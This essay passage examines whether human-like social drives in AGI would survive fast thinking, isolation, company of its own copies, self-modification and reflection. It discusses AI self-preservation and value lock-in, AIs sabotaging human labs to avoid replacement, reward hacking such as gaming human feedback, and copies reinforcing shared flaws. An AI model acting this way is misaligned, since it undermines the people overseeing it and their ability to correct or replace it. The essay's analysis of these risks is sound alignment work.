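Humans compensate for the limits of their feelings by calculating. A health minister can choose the vaccine that saves more children without grieving for any of them. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom defends this kind of "rational compassion", which he contrasts with empathy. Byrnes agrees with most of Bloom's practical advice but thinks ordinary sympathy is a large part of what makes people want to do the calculation. If Byrnes is right, an agent's sympathy would not have to grow with every extra victim, as long as it was strong enough to make the agent care about the total.

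### A thousand times faster

Human social drives work in a world where other people answer within seconds. Byrnes imagines AGIs that think at a hundred times human speed, and future hardware might make them even faster. The table shows how long some ordinary waits would feel to such an agent.

| Event | At 100 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second of eye contact | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |
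| A one-minute reply | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17 hours |
| A night's sleep (8 hours) | 33 days | 11 months |
| A one-day wait | 100 days | 2.7 years |

At the higher speed, a human face would hardly move. A smile that took half a second to form would take the agent eight minutes to watch. Every human it met would seem as unresponsive as the mothers in a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Edward Tronick and his colleagues. The mothers played with their infants as usual and then kept their faces blank for a few minutes. The babies smiled and gestured to win them back, and when that failed, many turned away.

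Approval would also become rare. A woman who gets twenty friendly smiles a day gets one every hour or so. An agent running at 1,000 times her speed that got the same twenty smiles a day would wait fifty subjective days for each. Meanwhile, it would get plenty of rewards from other things, such as solving problems.

Whether an agent's social drives would fade in isolation depends on what weakens them. Suppose first that they weaken simply as time passes, and that the agent's wish for human approval halves with every subjective month it goes unrewarded. At human speed, a day without company would reduce the wish by about 2 per cent. At 100 times human speed, a day would leave about a tenth of it, and at 1,000 times, less than a billionth.

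In a simplified example in Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the predictors that trigger innate reactions learn only while a person is attending to what is in front of him. They still respond when he is imagining or remembering, but they don't change. If social reactions work this way, an agent could spend subjective years thinking about people between conversations without weakening its feelings for them.

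That would preserve the reactions, but the agent's understanding would keep changing. Within a single human day, after 2.7 years of further thought, it might have replaced its concept of a person with something more like a detailed model of cells and information. A gut reaction attached to the old concept might then no longer apply.

One simple remedy is for designers to pause the agent while it waits, which no one can do to a lonely human. A company with fast-moving rivals might be reluctant to do this, though. Another is to let the agent talk to many people at once. If a thousand people each took a minute to answer, it would get a reply every subjective minute on average. But each person would still take 17 subjective hours to respond, so the experience would be more like exchanging letters than chatting with a friend.

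Byrnes worries that an AGI may develop adult social emotions only after a great many live conversations with real people, which would be slow and expensive to provide. If an AGI needed as much company as a child gets in fifteen years, developers would be tempted to substitute something faster.

### People cut off from company

Byrnes's imaginary pessimist says that people become unstable without social contact but doesn't cite the evidence that exists for this. The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 prisoners held in isolation at Pelican Bay in California. More than four-fifths reported irrational anger and social withdrawal, and about two-fifths reported hallucinations. He had no comparison group, though, and men in such units often have serious problems before they arrive. A year-long study of Colorado prisoners, published in 2010, found that most of those in isolation did not get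 worse, but critics have disputed its methods ever since.

Short isolation appears to make people want company more, although the experience of Haney's prisoners suggests that long isolation can make them avoid it. Livia Tomova and colleagues (2020) kept 40 volunteers alone for ten hours, without phones, and then scanned their brains. Pictures of people enjoying company produced a midbrain response similar to the one that pictures of food produced after ten hours of fasting.

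Isolation early in life seems to do the most harm. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children from orphanages to foster families or to continued institutional care. The fostered children formed more secure attachments, and those who moved before the age of about two generally did best. Some human social abilities apparently need responsive company during a certain period. If an AGI's copied drives had a similar requirement, speeding up its childhood but not its carers could deprive it of that company, much as an orphanage can deprive a child.

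Adults who have already formed their values may keep them better in isolation. Christopher Knight lived alone in the woods of Maine for 27 years and hardly spoke to anyone. He survived by burgling cabins about a thousand times and, according to Michael Finkel's *The Stranger in the Woods* (2017), never stopped feeling ashamed of it. His shame gives some support to the idea of pride without an audience, though it did not stop the burglaries. An agent running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 27 years in about ten days.

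All these people had a human need for company, and designers might omit it. Byrnes thinks loneliness has a separate brain circuit from the ones behind sympathy and approval, and he sees no use for it in an AGI. An agent without loneliness might not suffer as Haney's prisoners did. But it would also have one less reason to seek out people, and it might stop thinking about them in the long intervals between human replies.

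### Copies as company

Copies of the agent could provide company at its own speed. They would answer at once, their expressions (if any) would change as fast as its own, and there could be as many as the hardware allowed. No one has evidence on whether this would keep human-derived social drives healthy.

Copies of the agent could keep it company only if they set off its social detectors, and then it would also feel sympathy for them and want their approval. If the detectors responded only to humans, the agent would not favour its copies, but it would get nothing from their company either. The more completely the copies met its social needs, the more likely it would be to count them as its own people and humans as outsiders.

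Speed would make the imbalance worse. If a human took a day to reply, copies running at 1,000 times human speed could exchange opinions for nearly three subjective years in the meantime, long enough to develop customs, jokes and grievances. An agent could pick up its view of humans from its copies, as a colonial officer who dined only with other officers picked up their view of the local people.

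Copies would also be poor at correcting one another. Human friends notice each other's mistakes partly because they have different temperaments and experiences. If a flaw in the reward function made one agent slightly too fond of flattery, all its copies would share the flaw, and their approval would reinforce it. Designers could vary the copies, but then they would have to get many different designs right.

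A community of copies might still benefit humans if its members admired one another for treating humans well. Designers might also set the detectors so that copies relieved the agent's loneliness while only humans evoked its strongest sympathy. This is conceivable if, as Byrnes believes, loneliness has a separate circuit. But a desire lasts only while something rewards it, and humans would supply their rewards a thousand times more slowly than the copies would.

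## Whether the drives would survive reflection and self-modification

Slow human replies or interacting with copies of itself might unintentionally weaken an agent's drives. An agent that could edit its own code could also change them on purpose. It might decide that guilt was a nuisance, or think about ethics for a subjective century and conclude that its designers were confused about kindness. But it could also use this ability to protect its values, and according to a well-known argument, it would.

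### Gandhi and the pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi, who devoted his life to non-violence, a pill that will make him want to kill people. According to *Preference stability*, Gandhi will refuse if he knows what the pill does, because he expects that it would lead him to murder people and he now thinks this would be bad. He will refuse even though he might be quite happy about the murders afterwards.

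Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, has often used this example. The reasoning does not depend on Gandhi being good, since a program whose only goal was to make paperclips would also refuse to give up that goal, because the world would then contain fewer paperclips. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected almost all advanced AI systems to protect their goals in this way. Hinton relies on the same reasoning when he says that caring AIs would keep their caring instinct.

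Byrnes gives more everyday examples in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). A man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would turn down a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. An AGI could also avoid tempting experiences, but unlike a person, it could slow down the learning that alters its desires, or build itself a button to inspect each change and reject it before it took effect.

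An agent that learns from reward might seize its own reward function and set it to the maximum. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) sets such learners aside partly for that reason, and assumes an AI that cares directly about states of the world. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could also care about the world, because it would judge plans by its present desires. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, he imagines a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon would not respond by convincing himself that it is a paper circle taped to his ceiling. A reply on the same page points out that humans deceive themselves like this all the time, and many people do prefer a comforting belief about their marriage or health to finding out the truth.

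### What the argument assumes

Byrnes calls the tendency to protect one's desires a very strong default, but not inevitable. People often welcome changes in what they want and look back on them as growing wiser. For example, a radical teenager may tell his friends to shoot him if he ever becomes conservative, then become conservative at fifty and be glad they didn't.

Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he cares whether people die next year. A desire about one's own conduct today gives a weaker reason to refuse such a change. A woman who takes pride in keeping her promises need not mind much whether she will still keep them at eighty, unless she also cares about her life as a whole. This is a problem for the optimists, because pride in one's conduct seemed safer than a desire about outcomes precisely because it gave an agent less reason to control the future,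 including whether its pride would last.

Gandhi also has one overriding value, whereas an agent with copied drives would have several. The LessWrong user erratio asked whether Gandhi should take the pill if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous AI. A Gandhi who wanted as few deaths as possible might take it, while one who wanted never to be a killer would refuse. In a social-instinct AGI, sympathy might favour taking the pill and pride might favour refusing it.

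Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their goals, and blackmail could create one. An agent that loves people is easy to threaten because a ruthless rival can take hostages. The agent might therefore give itself such a strong dislike of giving in that nobody would bother to threaten it. This could be a sensible decision by its present values, since it would expect to save lives, but it would also leave the agent less moved by hostages than its designers had intended.

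An agent that would refuse a large change to its values can still accept a series of small ones. In the blogger Scott Alexander's story of "Murder-Gandhi", someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 per cent more willing to kill. He could do a lot of good with the money, and a man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's scruples is hardly dangerous, so he accepts. He objects slightly less to the next pill, because he now has slightly fewer scruples, but the money is worth just as much. If the first pill was worth taking, so is every later one, until he has no scruples left. Gandhi can avoid this only by looking ahead and, before he takes the first pill, binding himself to stop at some point.

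Finally, an agent needs settled values before it can protect them, and a young brain-like AGI would still be forming its own. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that learns its values by asking people questions. It could ask the people most likely to give the answer it already favoured, or wait until they were tired, so its early preferences would influence the values it ended up with. Byrnes similarly expects that the desires an AGI locked in would depend on which it acquired first, and perhaps even on the random numbers its training started from. An agent that succeeded in protecting its values would also preserve any mistakes its designers had made in shaping them.

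### An upgrade as a dangerous stranger

Gandhi knows what the pill would do to him, but *Preference stability* concedes that a less advanced agent might not know which changes to itself would preserve its preferences. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI in this position would have good reason not to modify itself.

Salib, a law professor, starts from the standard reasons for humans to fear a more capable AI. It may not share human goals, it will probably find power and resources useful whatever its goals are, and nobody knows how to make sure it has the right ones. An AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor, even one that was a rewritten version of itself.

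Copying the reward function would not solve the problem. In Salib's example, a program rewards an AI for making paperclips, and the AI learns to love bending metal. It builds a better AI with the same reward function, but the new AI discovers that casting paperclips is faster and learns to love casting, which is a disaster from the first AI's point of view. Salib also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a world with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, although half were useless. Similarly, an AGI with copied social drives might learn to love honest conversation, while an upgraded version with the same drives might learn to love something that only resembles it.

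According to Salib, whether an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which it acquired three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and making the improved version share its goals. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and making the improved version share its goals is the hardest, since nobody has managed it. He therefore expects an AI of roughly human ability to prefer to wait. He predicts that AI ability would plateau at that level if the choice were left to AIs, so rapid progress driven by human developers would not refute him.

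If Salib is right, the drives have some protection from reckless self-modification. But his reasoning applies less well to a brain-like AGI, which would keep learning, and so keep changing, whether or not it chose to upgrade. Competition might also force agents to upgrade, as it does companies. Salib thinks AIs could resist such a race better than humans, partly because they might be able to show one another their code. He adds that they might also sabotage human laboratories to stop anyone from building a replacement, which would protect their values at the expense of people's choices.

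### Who would give up kindness?

People can't yet modify themselves much, but psychologists have asked whether they would want to. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than traits like concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists kindness and empathy as the most fundamental of nineteen traits, and reflexes as the least. People's most common worry about the drugs was that taking them would make them less authentic.

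An agent with human-like pride might also regard its kindness as part of who it is and leave it unchanged. But the study was about increasing traits, not removing them. Someone who refuses a pill that would make him kinder is protecting both his existing kindness and his existing unkindness.

The reluctance was also easy to overcome. When advertisements described a drug as enabling people's fundamental selves instead of enhancing them, people became as interested in changing fundamental traits as in changing the others. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) cited this finding against the claim that few people want more empathy. The finding should worry anyone who hopes a sense of identity will keep an agent's values in place, because a clever agent could describe removing its guilt as freeing its real self.

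People would have reasons to want to remove the pain of sympathy. A nurse on a children's cancer ward may lie awake thinking about her patients and be too tired to help them the next day. She might gladly take a pill that stopped the pain if she would still want the children to get better. In Byrnes's model, though, a desire lasts only while something rewards it, and the pain of a friend's distress is half of Sympathy Reward. She would care just as much the morning after taking the pill, but perhaps not a year later. An agent that understood this and still wanted to help would either keep the pain or find another way to maintain the desire.

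Guilt is a harder case, because it often stops people from doing what they otherwise want. Whether an agent saw its guilt as a conscience or a defect would depend partly on whom it admired, just as a person's friends affect whether he sees reading in bed as something he really wants or as an addiction. An agent that admired compassionate people would have a reason to keep painful feelings like guilt, while one that admired cool efficiency might want to get rid of them. Byrnes says in a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he thinks all his proposals would be "reflectively stable, if they work at all", meaning that the agent would choose to keep its motives, though he adds that he didn't think about it too carefully.

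Reflection could damage the drives even if the agent liked all of them. Omohundro predicts in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals. A program that likes both chess and checkers, for example, has to decide how much each game is worth. Inconsistent preferences can also waste resources. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each exchange and end up with the drink he started with.

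An agent could make its taste for board games more precise without doing harm, but doing the same to sympathy and respect for people's choices might be harmful. It would mean giving each an exact weight, and a weight that works at one level of power can lead the agent to force bliss on people at another. Most decent people have never settled how much pleasure would justify overriding a friend's wishes. They just don't do it, and an agent that insisted on a precise answer might arrive at something worse than that simple restraint.

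### Keep learning, or stop?

Designers might hope to prevent all this by deciding themselves when the agent's values should stop changing. Byrnes has struggled with two versions of that decision. One is the visceral reaction updating dilemma, which applies to all of an agent's gut reactions, not only its shame at lying.

If reward keeps training these reactions, they fit the reward function better and better, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward includes people's positive feedback, the agent may begin by doing good work for them but eventually discover that it can get perfect feedback by kidnapping their families. Designers can correct the mistakes they think of, but as the agent keeps learning, it will tend to find the ones they missed.

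If the reactions stop learning, the agent keeps the desires it had at that moment while its understanding continues to develop. Byrnes imagines designers who find the concept "human flourishing" in an AGI's mind, make it intensely desirable and prevent that desire from changing. A concept is a bundle of associations, which agree in familiar cases but can conflict in others. Suppose the agent could argue an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. He might be happier afterwards, but the idea would horrify him now, and the frozen desire doesn't determine whether his later happiness or his present horror matters more. New technology would produce stranger conflicts between such associations.

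It is easy to underestimate how much trouble an AGI with a frozen concept of flourishing and no social instincts would have with new cases. When a person asks whether some odd future counts as flourishing, he imagines living in it, notices how he feels and thinks again. His concept seems to handle new cases well because he can draw on his moral feelings, and the AGI would have nothing similar. This is one of the better arguments for copying the drives and keeping them active, although an agent can learn to exploit an active drive.

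Designers might pause only some of the learning. Byrnes thinks evolution did this with compassion, which people do not unlearn when they are alone. He imagines Omega, an all-powerful being that hates aliens. On the first day, Omega offers to save 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes presses a button that puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. The offers get worse until, on the tenth day, Omega offers a small bubble tea for his spouse if he destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering hurts him. An AI that got its rewards only from visible results would feel no such pain, and each time it secretly got away with something like this, it would become more willing to do it again.

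Byrnes later decided that he had overestimated the importance of this pause. Pausing can just as easily preserve a phobia, as when someone stays frightened of garden spiders after meeting thousands of harmless ones. It matters more that the reward depended on the right thing in the first place, in this case whether he believed the aliens were happy.

Byrnes's other problem, the "value drift dilemma", is about values as a whole. Designers could make some of them permanent, such as the belief that torture is bad, but they would make their own blind spots permanent too. If conscientious Europeans in 1700 had built an agent with permanent values, it might still be returning runaway slaves to their owners. Even a good rule could become brittle in unfamiliar cases. An agent forbidden to torture people would have to decide whether the rule covered a simulated mind, or a copy of a person that someone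 had edited to enjoy pain.

If designers leave the agent free to revise any of its values, it can learn from its mistakes, but they cannot predict what it will want after a thousand years of new ideas. For example, it might come to see the ban on torture as a superstition.

Byrnes finds both sides of both dilemmas intuitively unacceptable. He used to reject a plan because of one side, switch to another, then reject that because of the other side. He now leans towards leaving the agent's values open and letting its reactions keep changing as it learns, mostly because human life already works that way. He also thinks an AGI could use its foresight to preserve whatever mattered to it. If the AGI began as an adviser, it could think about some new technologies before anyone used them.

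The comparison with human life is only partly reassuring. Parents can't predict what their grandchildren will value either, but an agent that never aged could make a terrible conclusion permanent. It might also resolve the value drift dilemma in a way its designers don't want, because by Gandhi's reasoning, any agent has a motive to lock in its values as soon as it can.

### When the concepts dissolve

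A new idea can sometimes remove what a value was about without contradicting the value. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), by the computer engineer Wei Dai, describes this as a problem people share with AIs. We care about people, promises and pain, but physics describes a world of particles and fields, and nobody has worked out exactly how to translate one into the other. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Dai says losing faith in God is a mild case, because a world without God still contains oneself, other people and ordinary matter. A world made only of particles is much less familiar.

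Most people who accept modern physics still love their children, so values can clearly survive a change in how someone understands the world. It is less clear whether this is because people have found a good way to translate their values into the new terms, or because they simply don't think about particles in daily life. Byrnes suspects that most common-sense ideas about goodness rest on confused concepts that will "shatter into dust" when people understand the world better. He also thinks that hard philosophical thought could cause this without any new technology, so keeping an AGI in a closed laboratory would not prevent it.

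Losing a concept does not always make someone morally worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that there is no deep fact about what makes someone the same person over time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that this change of view made him less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people. This is one man's report, and his instincts still reacted to faces and voices whatever he believed about identity. But a social-instinct AGI would have such instincts too, and they might similarly preserve its concern for others when its theories change.

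Dai is less hopeful about how human values cope with new conditions. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he points out that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an obedient AI, used by people who mean no harm, could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could also offer them options they couldn't resist, as video games already do in a small way. If Dai is right, an agent with human-derived values would have the same weakness, and it would create many of the new conditions itself.

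### Would reflection lead to the same place?

Yudkowsky is more optimistic about how reflection would change human values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew more. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, wherever their wishes agreed.

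He had a biological reason to expect some agreement. A complex mental mechanism depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles those genes in every child, so the mechanism can work reliably only if nearly everyone has the same design. Nearly all people have lungs and can feel shame, though they differ in height and temper.

But people who share the same innate drives can have them in different strengths. Byrnes expects these differences to explain much of human personality, and even small ones might matter a great deal in an agent that could have whatever it wanted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Many people fear AIs because a mind that pursued slightly wrong values to the limit could create a future that humans would find worthless. Carlsmith asks why the same argument does not apply between one human and another,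 or between a person and his future self. He is mainly challenging those who distrust AI values but trust human ones, so he does not need to show that human values really diverge that far.

Two agents could agree about ordinary life and disagree completely about utopia. In an invented example, Ann and Ben both care about pleasure and friendship. Ann adds them together, counting pleasure 10 per cent more. Ben multiplies them, because he thinks either is worthless without the other.

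| Pleasure | Friendship | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8.4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 25 |
| 6 | 5 | 11.6 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 105 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0 | 110 | 0 |

Nobody could tell Ann and Ben apart by watching them choose among the first three rows. But if Ann gained the power to divide 100 units as she liked, she would put everything into pleasure, leaving Ben with nothing he valued even though she would gain less than 5 per cent.

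That small gain is also a reason for hope, because Ann would probably choose the even split if she cared even slightly about what Ben wanted, or if he had anything to offer her. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider such possibilities in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will come to recognise the right values and act on them, even with plenty of time to reflect. They put more hope in partial agreement and bargains between those who still differ, though they warn that threats could spoil these bargains. If one agent held all the power, humans might have little to bargain with, so they would depend on it caring what they wanted.

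Other writers have made a better case for fuller convergence. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, as if their supporters had been climbing one mountain from different sides. Peter Singer's expanding circle is a historical version of the same hope. Salib mentions a stronger possibility, that there are moral facts which any sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise and adopt. The agent's original drives would then hardly matter, provided that those facts supported treating humans well.

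Most moral philosophers have not been persuaded by Parfit's argument that the main moral theories converge. Present agreement may also be shallow, since people who would build very different utopias all want peace and clean water first. A social-instinct AGI would at least start its reflection closer to humans than a paperclip maximiser would. One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that the best of human morality came from culture and explicit reasoning rather than instinct, citing utilitarian concern for everyone, which hardly anybody felt before the eighteenth century. Byrnes answers that such movements still draw on innate feelings like compassion. Nobody campaigns for a cause that appeals to no innate feeling, such as making trees have an even number of leaves. But xenophobia draws on innate feelings too, so shared instincts limit where reflection can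 end without ensuring that it ends somewhere good.

### Ethics professors and clever cooperators

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether moral reflection reliably improves people by comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. They asked several hundred American professors about voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and much else, and checked some of the answers against actual behaviour. Ethicists held stricter views on some questions, but did not clearly behave better on any of them.

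The gap between opinion and conduct was widest for eating meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating mammals such as cows and pigs was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers. That difference could easily have been due to chance. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that obscure ethics books, borrowed mostly by specialists, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from libraries than similar books on other areas of philosophy.

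This counts against the idea that understanding right and wrong is enough to make someone act well, but ethics professors are an unusual sample. Some may study ethics because they enjoy the arguments. *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (Schwitzgebel, 2019) suggests another explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist might conclude that everyone should give away half their income, see that his colleagues don't, and feel no worse than average. A superhuman agent might have no peers, which would remove both this excuse and the shame they might cause.

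Teaching ethics can have some effect. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer assigned discussion groups from four large university classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, and examined what the students then bought on campus with their dining cards. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) reports that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. The same team found a similar fall, from 51 to 42 per cent, in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021).

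These experiments are more informative than the survey because the researchers assigned the material and used receipts to track what students actually bought. One reading and an hour of discussion changed what some of them ate. But students could have cheese pizza instead of a burger, and most of those who had bought meat before evidently kept buying it. The result supports a modest influence of argument on conduct when acting well requires little sacrifice.

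Intelligence also seems to help without any special moral study, at least in games that test cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Garett Jones's *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008) pooled experiments from American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their university's average admissions test score. Universities differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence by itself. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), by Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, made a better comparison by sorting students into groups according to an intelligence test. The groups cooperated about equally at first, but after many rounds the more intelligent groups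 were cooperating nearly all the time, and cooperation in the others had declined.

The advantage appeared when players had to weigh a quick gain from cheating against the later loss of a partner's cooperation. More intelligent players were apparently better at seeing that cheating would lose them more than it gained. Stephen Burks and colleagues found something similar among about a thousand trainee truck drivers in *Cognitive Skills Affect Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment* (2009). Trainees with higher test scores returned more money to partners who had been generous and less to partners who hadn't. They were better at matching their conduct to what the other person had done for them. A superhuman agent with the same skill would quickly notice that humans could do little for it.
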